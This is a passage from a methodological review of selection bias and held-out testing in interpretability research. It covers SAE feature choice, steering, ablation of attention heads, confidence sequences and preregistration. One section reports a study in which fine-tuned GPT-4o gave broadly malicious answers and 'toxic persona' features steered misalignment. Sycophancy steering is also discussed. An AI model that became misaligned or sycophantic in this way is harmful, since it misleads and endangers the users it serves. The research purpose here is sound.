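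Someone who published only the best SAE would report that SAEs beat the simple method by ten points. Testing that SAE on new galaxies might well confirm its score, because it may really be good at this task. But the result would still be weak evidence about SAEs of that size and sparsity in general, since Kendiukhov trained only one of them. For another configuration, three SAEs that differed only in their random seed recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Testing a claim about a type of SAE therefore requires new training runs as well as new data.

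### Ways of choosing a feature

| Basis for the choice | What researchers examine | Does it use the effect they later report? |
|---|---|---|
| Label or top activations | Texts on which the feature is most active | No |
| Correlation | Whether the feature is more active when the unsteered model shows the behaviour | No, but it may use the same prompts and behaviour scores |
| Gradient estimate | How the output would respond to a very small change in the feature | Yes, approximately, if the output measure is the same |
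| Measured effect | How the output changes under steering or ablation | Yes, if the output measure is the same |

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) correlated each feature's activation during an answer with whether the answer was correct. They then compared two versions of their method. One steers with the most correlated feature in each layer, and the other keeps only those features that improve results on validation data.

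On Gemma-2-2B, the first version raised the score on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, from 46.6% to 73.8%. The pruned version raised it to 66.1%. The pruned version did better on only three of eight benchmarks, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between random seeds. Selecting features for their effect on validation data did not reliably produce a larger effect in the final test.

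### 800 false positives

Choosing features by their correlation with a behaviour avoids using the intervention's effect, but it involves a very large number of tests. Suppose a researcher tests 16,000 features at the 5% level and none is associated with the behaviour. About 0.05 × 16,000 = 800 will still pass. If 200 features do matter and the test detects 160 of them, the researcher will select about 950 features, of which about 790 are false positives.

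When a search covers many features, an irrelevant one can show a strong correlation by chance. *CorrSteer* searches about 400,000 features across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. If all of them were irrelevant and independent, the highest correlation over 100 prompts would typically be about 0.45.

Dividing the 5% threshold by 16,000 would make even one false positive unlikely, but it would also miss many features with real effects. Instead, researchers often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features they select. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the last position *i* at which the p-value is no more than *q* × *i*/*m*, where *q* is the target rate, and selects every feature up to that point.

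Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the rate with knockoffs, synthetic copies to compare with the real features. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and kept the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features. This first selection did not use the reviews' sentiment labels, so it did not favour features that happened to match them.

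Each of the 512 features then received a copy. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features, but Enkhbayar generated them without the labels, so they add no information about sentiment. A classifier used all 1,024 originals and copies to predict whether a review was positive. The score for feature *j* compares the weight on the original with the weight on its copy:

*W_j* = |weight of original *j*| − |weight of copy *j*|

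If a feature adds nothing, its copy is as likely to win as the original. The number of copies that win by at least *t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless originals win by at least *t*. The procedure selects every feature with a score of at least *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

With *q* set to 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 copies beat their originals by that margin.

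The guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so it does not establish that "at most 10%" of these 129 features are false, as some of the paper's wording suggests. It also requires copies that match the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for activations that are never negative and usually zero. The paper also concludes that the other 383 features are noise, but the result does not show this, because a feature can fail a test when the evidence for it is merely weak.

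The method controls false associations but does not guard against false causal claims. The labels describe the reviews, so the analysis does not cover what the model writes, and Enkhbayar did not steer or ablate any feature. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a statistical association does not necessarily imply causal importance.

### What an association says about an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. In one of their examples, an activation consists of two numbers that are equal unless someone intervenes, and the output depends only on the second. The first number correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it alone has no effect. A model that used only the first number would produce the same observations, so running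 more prompts without intervening would not distinguish the two models.

The same problem arises whenever an intervention moves activations in a direction that ordinary prompts do not explore. Researchers who have access to the model can get the missing information from its gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation. Guo and colleagues use it much as edge attribution patching does, multiplying it by the change in the activation:

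α = average over prompts of Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)

Here *H* is the activation, Δ(*H*) is the change the researcher makes to it, and *F* is the log-probability of the answer.

They tested the estimate on GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, using a feature-importance method called FDFI with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and evaluated them on 1,755 others. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe to each feature. The probe predicts an effect from how the feature and the output vary together.

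For steering, the gradient estimate was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe's coefficient. In tests with very small steering steps, the gradient was much closer than the coefficient to the real effect. When ablating a single feature caused a change, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%.

The probe's figures look worse than chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe often made that prediction because it reads only the last token of the prompt, where many features are never active. Probes that averaged over all the tokens almost never predicted no change, but the direction of the effect they predicted still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features.

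The strongest evidence about choosing features comes from a test on held-out prompts. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task on four-fifths of the prompts and ablated them on the remaining fifth, rotating so that each fifth was held out once. Features chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had a larger effect than FDFI's choices in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. The team designed this comparison after seeing their main results, but before running it. The test measures the size of the change, and a larger change is not always more useful.

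The gradient is less helpful at the strengths people use for steering. In a separate comparison of FDFI-selected features, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering response in all 28 combinations when the steps were small. It did so in 16 when the steps were as large as the feature's highest observed activation, and in 5 when they were five times larger. Random choice would succeed in about 3. FDFI's ranking succeeded in 3 at the first of these larger sizes and 2 at the second, even though every candidate had passed a false-discovery test.

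Other studies find that scores based on activations are a poor guide to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) audited features in multiple-choice questions and found that the effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases for selected features and 46.6% for randomly chosen active ones.

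### Choosing by output

Since associations are unreliable, it makes sense to choose features by what they do to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed a quick way to do this. They compare each feature's direction with the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly with the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that now ranks highest:

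*P* = (1 − rank of token / vocabulary size) × probability of token

output score = *P*(steered) − *P*(unsteered)

The two scores are rarely high for the same feature. One feature in an early layer of Gemma responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

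In their main test, Arad and colleagues took 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. They steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted how many of the feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference.

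This test is partly circular because the filter keeps features that make the listed tokens more likely, and the evaluation then counts those tokens. "In my experience," is also one of the 50 openings, but that overlap is too small to matter much. The result is useful because it shows that an effect on the next token predicts an effect on longer text, but it isn't independent evidence that the features steer the model towards a concept. Arad and colleagues also picked the best of 12 strengths for each feature and mention no separate data for that choice.

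Their second test, on the AxBench benchmark, filters features without circularity. A language model judged whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The team kept AxBench's even split between tuning and test instructions, with five of each per concept. Filtering at an output score of 0.1 raised the average rating (out of 2) from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

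These are gains of 86% and 21%. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the filtered results with AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which were lower than the team's own unfiltered scores. Arad and colleagues also reported test results for all four thresholds they tried. The highest threshold did best at both layers, so choosing it probably inflated the gains somewhat, but too little to account for the gain at layer 20.

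A bigger problem is that AxBench assigns one feature to each concept at each layer, so discarding a feature also removes its concept from the average. The filtered score covers only concepts whose feature was kept, while the published scores for other methods cover all of them. The test supports using the output score to predict which features will steer well, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs can compete with other methods on the same concepts.

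Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose filtering features instead by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with six sparsity levels and five architectures. For each SAE, they ranked the features by this change, divided them into tiers, tested subsets for steering and kept "the best per SAE". They then reported an average steering gain of 52.52% over filtering by output score.

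As they describe it, this step is circular, because they choose the subset by steering performance, which is also the result they report. They used separate instructions to choose the steering strength but mention no such split for choosing the subset. The size of the gain is also unclear. Their average scores for the three models imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, but averaging percentage gains over individual SAEs could produce a higher figure, especially if some SAEs started from very low scores.

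The paper's conclusion about interpretability has a related problem. Before filtering, SAEs with easier-to-interpret features steered slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.30). Wang, Hu and colleagues then correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from filtering and found almost no relationship (−0.07). The percentage gain is measured relative to the SAE's score before filtering, so it tends to be smaller for SAEs that already steered well. The correlation could therefore fall even if interpretable SAEs still steered better after filtering.

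### Ten features out of 2.1 million

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched a much larger dictionary of 2.1 million features. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. On the same 44 prompts they used to measure this, they found the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most after fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

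The misalignment scores reported for those ten features come from the same 44 prompts used to pick them, so the effect sizes are circular. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the original GPT-4o was not broadly misaligned and random variation would seldom make it look so. Steering in the opposite direction also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, but again on the same prompts. The ranking of the ten features is less certain, including the finding that one "toxic persona" feature has the strongest control. Scoring all ten on new prompts would show whether that feature still ranks first.

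A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses the same rule to set steering strength, choosing the value that produces the most misalignment within the 10% limit on incoherence.

Researchers can use features' effects on the output without selecting directly for the result they want. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) takes the 300 features most specific to a task and discards those that barely change the next-token probabilities on held-out prompts, without checking whether the change is the desired one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune, and selects and scores features on different images. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) trains a model to predict which features will steer cleanly, then tests it on unseen features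 with fresh text.

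## How can the reported effect be kept independent of the choice of settings?

Researchers can search as widely as they like for a good layer, head or feature if they then measure its effect on examples that played no part in the search. They usually do this by dividing the examples into construction, tuning and test data, but information from the test set can still easily leak into the search.

### Three sets of prompts and one final test

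Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed all five steps of the procedure while steering four chat models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

1. Divide the examples before running any experiment. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples for construction, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. The smallest dataset, on willingness to accept correction, had 204, 68 and 68.
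2. Build the intervention from the construction data alone. Raj computed a steering vector for every layer.
3. Choose every setting on the tuning data. Raj compared strengths of +1 and −1 at all layers, then tried strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. To choose the strength, Raj took the one that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy too far on three general benchmarks.
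4. Freeze the layer, strength, metric, judge, exclusions and criterion for success.
5. Run the frozen intervention once on the test data and report the result. Raj's rule was that "failure never triggers reselection".

The behavioural gains ranked in nearly the same order on the tuning and test data (rank correlation 0.945). This correlation doesn't measure how much choosing settings on the tuning data inflated the gains, because the order would stay the same if every gain were a fifth smaller on the test data.

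The limit on lost accuracy was harder to meet on new questions than on the data used to choose the settings. Raj allowed losses of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit on each benchmark. Every chosen setting met its limit on the data used to choose it. On new questions, where settings also had to show a clear behavioural gain to pass, 37.5% passed at the 1-point limit, 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points.

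A search for the strongest setting within a limit tends to end close to that limit, where settings often pass or fail by chance. The 1-point limit was also about the smallest change that could be detected with the benchmarks. If steering changed whether 5% of 1,500 answers were correct, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the lower end of the interval would be about 1 point below zero, so a harmless setting would often fail. The low pass rate is therefore partly due to having too few questions.

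### When there are too few prompts to divide

A researcher with only 100 prompts may be reluctant to set half of them aside. Cross-validation uses every prompt both to choose settings and to measure the effect, but never both in the same round. The researcher splits the prompts into five groups of 20. In each of five rounds, they find the best setting on 80 prompts and measure its effect on the remaining 20, holding out a different group each time.

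If the steering vector is already fixed, cross-validation needs no more model runs than an ordinary sweep. The researcher saves a score for each prompt at each setting and calculates everything else from those scores. If the vector must also be built from the same 100 prompts, the procedure needs a second loop inside the first, called nested cross-validation. Within each group of 80 prompts, the researcher builds vectors on 60 and compares settings on the other 20, rotating until all 80 have been used for comparison. They then rebuild the vector on all 80 with the best setting and test it on the 20 prompts set aside at the start.

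The average score describes the whole procedure of building a vector and choosing its settings, but it may not describe any single setting, because the chosen layer might be 14 in one round and 20 in another. To publish one vector, a researcher can build it from all the data and report the nested score as an estimate of how well it should work. The error bars need care because any two rounds share 60 of their 80 training prompts, so the rounds are far from independent.

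Another option is to subtract the expected optimism, which a researcher can estimate by resampling the data, from the original estimate. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners*, some corrections of this kind made the estimate too low on average when the candidates were close.

### How test data leaks into the search

A random split can put nearly identical prompts on both sides. Researchers often generate prompts from templates, and all the prompts from one template may depend on the same quirk of wording. The choice of template can matter, as Wu and colleagues' circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. To avoid this overlap in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) sorted the templates, names, objects and places for indirect object identification into four groups before generating any sentences,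 so no two sets of prompts share any of them.

Another risk is that the same prompts appear in both the tuning and test data. In Kelkar and colleagues' study of sycophancy, random splits put some questions in both sets. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used separate batches to choose and test attention heads, but three of their four prompt formats allowed only one prompt per condition. For those formats, both batches contained copies of the same prompt. The team acknowledges this and gives no confidence intervals over prompts for them.

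The test data can also influence the choice of metric, for instance when a researcher blames a disappointing test score on a strict judge and switches to another. If the first judge really was faulty, the researcher should report both scores and try the new judge on new prompts. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), on monitoring success with vision-language models, gives a small example of reporting both. The team's frozen script counted some cases that their general rule excluded, so they published the result with and without those cases.

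Each time a researcher looks at the test score and then changes the intervention, the test set serves as tuning data, so repeated use makes it a less independent check. Hu and Tang had models repeatedly revise a prompt against the same 16 items, and the results show how inflated the final score can become.

### Five attention heads in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang generated 200 prompts and split them into two halves of 100 before measuring the effect of any head. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The five heads with the largest effects on the first half became the candidates.

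On the second half, ablating a candidate lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. A drop of that size cuts the word's typical probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the candidates. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

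The two halves ranked the heads almost identically, which suggests that selection bias was small in this case. If their rank correlation of 0.974 is used as the reliability λ, the earlier formula for unequal settings gives an optimism of about 0.4 standard errors for the top head, compared with 2.6 if all the heads were equally important. A researcher who skipped the split would probably have reported much the same effect. However, this stability applies to only one kind of prompt, because both halves use the same template and pool of words. Huang also tried only one split.

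The evidence that the heads specialise in copying was weaker. Huang ablated the same heads on 200 addition problems and subtracted the damage to addition from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the heads' average effect on addition was about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of their effect on copying. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, and about one in thirteen had a difference at least as large as the candidates' (p = 0.078).

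Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 prompts per task, and to publishing it whatever the outcome. In that run, the effect on copying again exceeded that of every random set, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Someone who had stopped before this run might have described the earlier result as a promising trend.

Splitting the data could not have prevented this, because Huang had chosen the heads for their effect on other copying prompts, so selection had not inflated the first specificity figure. The stronger claim needed a separate test, which it failed on GPT-2. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the same procedure found five heads with a difference of 0.492 nats. None of 1,000 random sets matched that difference, so the method can support a claim of specificity when the evidence exists.

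### Testing the same heads on another task

A researcher can make the test harder by keeping the heads fixed and changing the task. Li and colleagues did this with Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 attention heads. They first measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when they changed the number of each symbol in a string, for example from 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As to 150 Bs, 50 Cs and 50 As. Neither answer was correct, and the change in preference, which they call the count effect, served only as a behavior to trace to particular heads.

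They looked for small sets of heads where ablating the set removed most of the count effect and patching in the heads' average outputs from the other condition reproduced it. They then ablated eight heads, chosen using only symbolic prompts with the answers "yes" and "no", while the model answered questions in English.

Each English prompt contained sixteen reports about an item that was, for example, either open or closed. Some reports stated directly that it was open, and others ruled out that it was closed. The model had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. Each state word appeared eight times in the reports, so the model could not get the answer by counting words. It was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

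| Eight heads ablated | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Chosen on English prompts | 15.2 points |
| Chosen on symbolic prompts | 8.2 points |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The search used no English prompts, so luck on the symbolic prompts can't have inflated the 8.2 points. The heads it found had about half the effect of those chosen for the English task, so much of what it found seems to matter for that task too. In a larger repeat with eight new pairs of states, the losses ranged from 4.9 points for GPT-2 to 8.6 for Pythia-1B.

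The result is weaker because Li and colleagues did not compute the confidence intervals that their own criterion for the original experiment required, and because the larger repeat chose its heads with only one random seed. Both tasks also end in yes or no, so the heads may help to write the answer without weighing any evidence. The team accepts that the experiment can't distinguish between these two roles.

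Another of their tests suggests that strong reuse is uncommon. They drew 256 random pairs of answer words before running the model and kept every pair in the results, however weak. They tested heads chosen for one pair on all the others in each of the four prompt formats. The heads met the standard for both removing and reproducing the count effect in only 6% of cases.

### Repeating the whole search on scrambled labels

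Random heads are a fair comparison on new data, but not on the data used for the search. The search chose the heads that scored best on that data, so they can look better than random heads there even if no head matters. To correct for this, a researcher can run the same search on data from which the real effect has been removed.

Li and colleagues paired each prompt containing many Bs with a matching prompt containing few. For each pair, they randomly decided whether to swap the labels "high" and "low". They then repeated the whole search: ranking all the heads, shortlisting 192, testing those one at a time to leave 48, and adding heads to the set until it met the stopping rule. They scored the resulting set on evaluation data with labels scrambled in the same way.

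After *B* scrambled searches, of which *c* score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *c*) / (*B* + 1)

The real search scored 2.69, and none of the 99 scrambled searches matched it, so *p* = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 scrambled searches. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 complete scrambled searches, which would require a lot of compute for a large model.

This procedure can deal with selection even when a researcher has no data to spare. In the sweep of 256 useless settings, for instance, it compares the winner's 64% with the winning scores of other useless sweeps, which are also about 64%, instead of with 50%. It requires enough distinct examples to scramble. Li and colleagues could apply it only to the format with randomly ordered symbols, because the others had a single pair of prompts. Rejecting the scrambled-label hypothesis doesn't show that the chosen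 heads are the only ones that could explain the effect.

### Stopping early and testing many candidates

Running a large model is expensive, so researchers often look at the results partway through and stop once they seem clear. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value only if the sample size is fixed in advance. With ten equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and it grows with more looks. A researcher who stops at the first impressive result is especially likely to stop at one of the misses.

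Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, allows for this. The researcher first states the quantity to be estimated, or estimand:

θ = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)], with *X* drawn from 𝒟 and *I* drawn from Π

Here 𝒟 is the population of prompts, Π is the population of interventions, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, *Y* might be the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores. To define Π, the researcher must say which interventions the claim covers, such as light or heavy swapping of activations.

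If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, the average score lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. To make the guarantee hold at every *n* at once, Asiaee spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points:

δ_*n* = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

*b_n* = √(ln(2/δ_*n*) / 2*n*)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the δ_*n* add up to δ. The intervals of half-width *b_n* form a confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them contains the true value. The researcher may therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

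For δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, this freedom widens the margin from 3 percentage points with a fixed sample size to 7 with the confidence sequence. A second version removes most of this increase by testing each possible value of θ with a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against that value as the scores come in. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval consists of the values against which the gambler has not yet reached 20. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 quickly against wrong values, and the interval becomes narrow.

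This reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from about 7 points to 0.5 on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. One circuit of 13 heads restored an estimated 97.2% of the behaviour. The betting version needed 102 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%, and 357 to establish that it was at least 95%. The simpler version needed 1,875 tests to establish 90% and couldn't establish 95% within 2,000. Asiaee also simulated a researcher who checked after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level required.

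A confidence sequence stays valid if an experiment is stopped early, but it doesn't account for switching to a better-looking layer halfway through, because the new layer is a new candidate. For a scan of *K* candidates, Asiaee's simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each candidate's interval an error rate of δ/*K*. The probability that all *K* intervals contain their true values is then at least 1 − δ, whether or not the candidates are independent. The same guarantee therefore holds for the interval of whichever candidate is selected.

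In the example with 256 settings and 100 prompts, the correction widens the winner's margin from ±10 points to about ±19, so a useless setting that scored 64% no longer appears to beat 50%. But the estimate is still 64%, which is too high. Testing the winner on 50 separate prompts would give an unbiased estimate with a narrower margin of ±14 points. With fewer than about nine candidates, however, the corrected interval from all 100 prompts is narrower than the interval from 50 of them. The correction also depends on *K* including every candidate the researcher tried, even those later abandoned.

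Asiaee adds that even a narrow interval does not guarantee that the metric captures "the desired notion of mechanistic truth". The accompanying checklist calls for stating 𝒟, Π and the score, reporting a confidence sequence, and either correcting for the number of candidates or admitting that the intervals are optimistic.

### Keeping the test set hidden

All these methods rely on researchers not to use the test data when choosing settings. *MIB* reduces the temptation by withholding some of that data. Mueller and colleagues publish training, validation and public test sets for four tasks and keep a private test set on their own system. To compete on finding circuits, researchers upload either a score for each component or connection, or nine circuits of different sizes. The benchmark averages performance over a range of sizes, so researchers gain nothing by reporting only the threshold with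 the best result.

Scores on the public and private sets were often close. On GPT-2 small, one version of EAP-IG scored 1.85 on the public prompts for indirect object identification and 1.89 on the private ones, which use new names and objects. Random circuits scored 0.25 on both. But on the harder science questions, the same method's score for a Llama model fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, and several other methods fell to a similar level. Tuning is unlikely to have caused such a large shared drop. A more likely cause is a difference in the questions or in how the circuits were run.

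Hidden tests require somebody to maintain the system and pay for the runs, and everyone has to accept the organisers' choice of models, prompts and metrics. Some of the hidden sets are small, with only 50 questions for one multiple-choice task. Others may not be well hidden. The science questions come from a public dataset, and the sizes of the two test sets suggest that Mueller and colleagues divided its published test questions in half. If so, anyone could find the private half by removing the public half from the full set.

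Repeated submissions can also make a hidden set a less independent test, because each score gives entrants a little information about it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on *MIB* whose leaderboard remains open to new entries. Limiting each team's submissions, or replacing the private questions from time to time, would slow this leakage.

### Writing the analysis down first

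Preregistration addresses the choices that a data split leaves open. Before seeing the test results, researchers write down what they will measure and what would count as success. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) preregistered a study of sign errors, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. In these errors, a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation and does the rest correctly. They wanted to know which layers write the sign and whether steering there would change it.

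They studied five open models on two kinds of problem, determinants and integration by parts. For each model, they used one batch of cases to choose layers and a steering direction. Before measuring anything on the held-out cases, they recorded those choices in version control, along with six predictions, nearly all with numerical pass marks. They report that 23 of 29 scored predictions came true. One of the 23 was a steering test on Llama that they added after freezing the plan and labelled exploratory, so the strict count is 22 of 28.

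Fixing the layers in advance may have meant testing a weaker choice in Gemma. The plan named layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data suggested that layers 58 and 60 did more to write the sign. Agarwal and colleagues still scored the planned layers and recorded four near-misses. Steering passed anyway, changing the sign in 18 of 66 cases (27%) against a pass mark of 5%. However, the main text lists the layers as 58 and 60 and describes them as frozen on the first batch. The detailed steering results also contain 18 changed signs, so this inconsistency probably did not affect them.

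A plan also doesn't stop researchers from choosing which result to emphasise. In their abstract, Agarwal and colleagues highlight that steering reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs when Llama integrated by parts. These were new cases, but the success rate was the highest of ten, which ranged from 4% to 93%. Picking the best of ten test results reintroduces selection optimism. Steering had reversed 8 of 12 such errors in the first batch, so the rate across both batches is 81%.

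"Preregistered" covers quite different levels of protection. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, it refers to files that the researchers dated or locked themselves, without a public registry. The paper notes that the team froze some later plans before the relevant runs, but that those plans are not original tests of the paper's current account. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a hash of its plan (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and the exact second the team froze it. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but the time appears only in the team's private repository, so they have to trust the team that the plan came before the results. Depositing the plan with an outside registry would settle the timing with little effort.

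Many interpretability researchers would say their work is exploratory, which makes it hard to fix settings in advance. Someone who opens up a model to see what is there can't name the important head beforehand and may not even know what to measure. A rigid plan could also lock in a poor choice, as it did for Gemma. These are good reasons to explore first, but they don't justify presenting an effect found by exploration as if it came from a test. A researcher can explore freely on one part of the data, write down what they think they have found, and test it on the rest.

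*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies how researchers grade automated explanations of neurons. After a pilot on 40 neurons and before extending the study, the team fixed the statistical test, ruled out later exclusions and wrote down three possible outcomes. They also set decision rules for the follow-up experiments, and published results such as "not shown" and "not resolved" alongside the rest.

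Testing the chosen settings on fresh data is easier for language models than for brain imaging, because a program can often generate thousands of new prompts in minutes. It is harder when the behaviour is rare. Agarwal and colleagues needed 4,050 determinant problems to collect 218 sign errors from Gemma, and a team that uses all its rare cases for exploration has none left for the test.

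## Which control interventions show that an effect is specific?

Testing on new prompts can confirm how much an intervention changes a model's behaviour. To show that the change comes from the claimed concept, researchers compare the intervention with a control that should lack the concept, such as a random direction. The comparison is fair only if both are tuned with the same search. If a researcher tried 256 combinations of layer and strength for the steering vector, each control vector needs the same 256 tries and the same selection rule.

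### Giving the control the same search

In the earlier example, the best of 256 useless settings reached about 64% on 100 prompts by luck. A random vector tested at a single setting scores about 50%, give or take 5 points, so the tuned vector will beat it in more than 99% of such experiments. If the random vector is also tuned over 256 settings, its best score is about 64% too, and each vector scores higher half the time.

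Testing both vectors on new prompts corrects for settings that scored well by chance, but not for tuning only one of the vectors. Suppose neither vector has anything to do with honesty, but each disrupts the model in a way that raises its honesty score from 50% to 70% at one of the 256 settings, and the two settings differ. A researcher who sweeps only one vector will usually find its good setting, and new prompts will confirm the 70%. The other vector scores 50% at that setting, so the tuned vector looks specific to honesty only because the researcher didn't sweep the other one.

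In their sycophancy study, Kelkar and colleagues tuned the strength of each role vector but not the strength of their ten random vectors. They compared each role vector with the random vectors at the strength where its score was furthest from the random average. On Gemma, the random vectors barely changed the score, and the critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy score by 0.76 on average at a strength of +200, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and by 1.10 at −200. The Judge vector lowered it by 1.70. Kelkar and colleagues could select either sign for a role vector. If they had also selected whichever sign lowered the score more for each random vector, and a vector's effects at the two signs were unrelated, the random vectors would have lowered the score by about 1.4 on average. They accept that part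 of the effect on Qwen may reflect a general sensitivity to disturbance.

One way to even out the search is to choose the settings on other concepts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this for 24 concepts in the Qwen3 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* To count as specific, a Paris vector had to make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, a Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. Between 71% and 100% of concepts passed, depending on the model. In an earlier test with fewer concepts and a hand-picked layer and strength, the pass rate varied between 25% and 88%. Neither city's vector benefited from tuning on its own results, although the random vectors were still tested at settings that suit concept vectors.

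The control also needs to match the search over directions. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), a study of random changes to a model's weights, proves that the expected gain from picking the best of *N* small changes grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*), the factor that set the ceiling on selection optimism. Unlike selection optimism, this gain persists on new data, because some random changes do point slightly towards the goal. On average, the winner has no effect on an unrelated task, so it also looks specific. The proof only requires a score that changes in proportion to a small push, so the same reasoning applies to steering vectors. The best of 1,000 random vectors should have a true effect about 3.2 standard deviations above their average.

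A researcher who picked one feature out of 1,000 by its measured effect should compare it with the best of 1,000 random directions. If a fixed procedure produced a single vector and the researcher tuned only its layer and strength, they should tune each random vector the same way but not select the best one.

### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

A control should also disturb the model as much as the real vector does. Researchers usually give the two vectors the same length, but a long vector can have very little effect if later layers hardly respond to its direction. If the real vector has a larger effect than a random vector of equal length, the reason may only be that it disturbed the model more.

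Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the unsteered model gives a possible next token *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the steered model gives it *q*(*w*), then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) ln[*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

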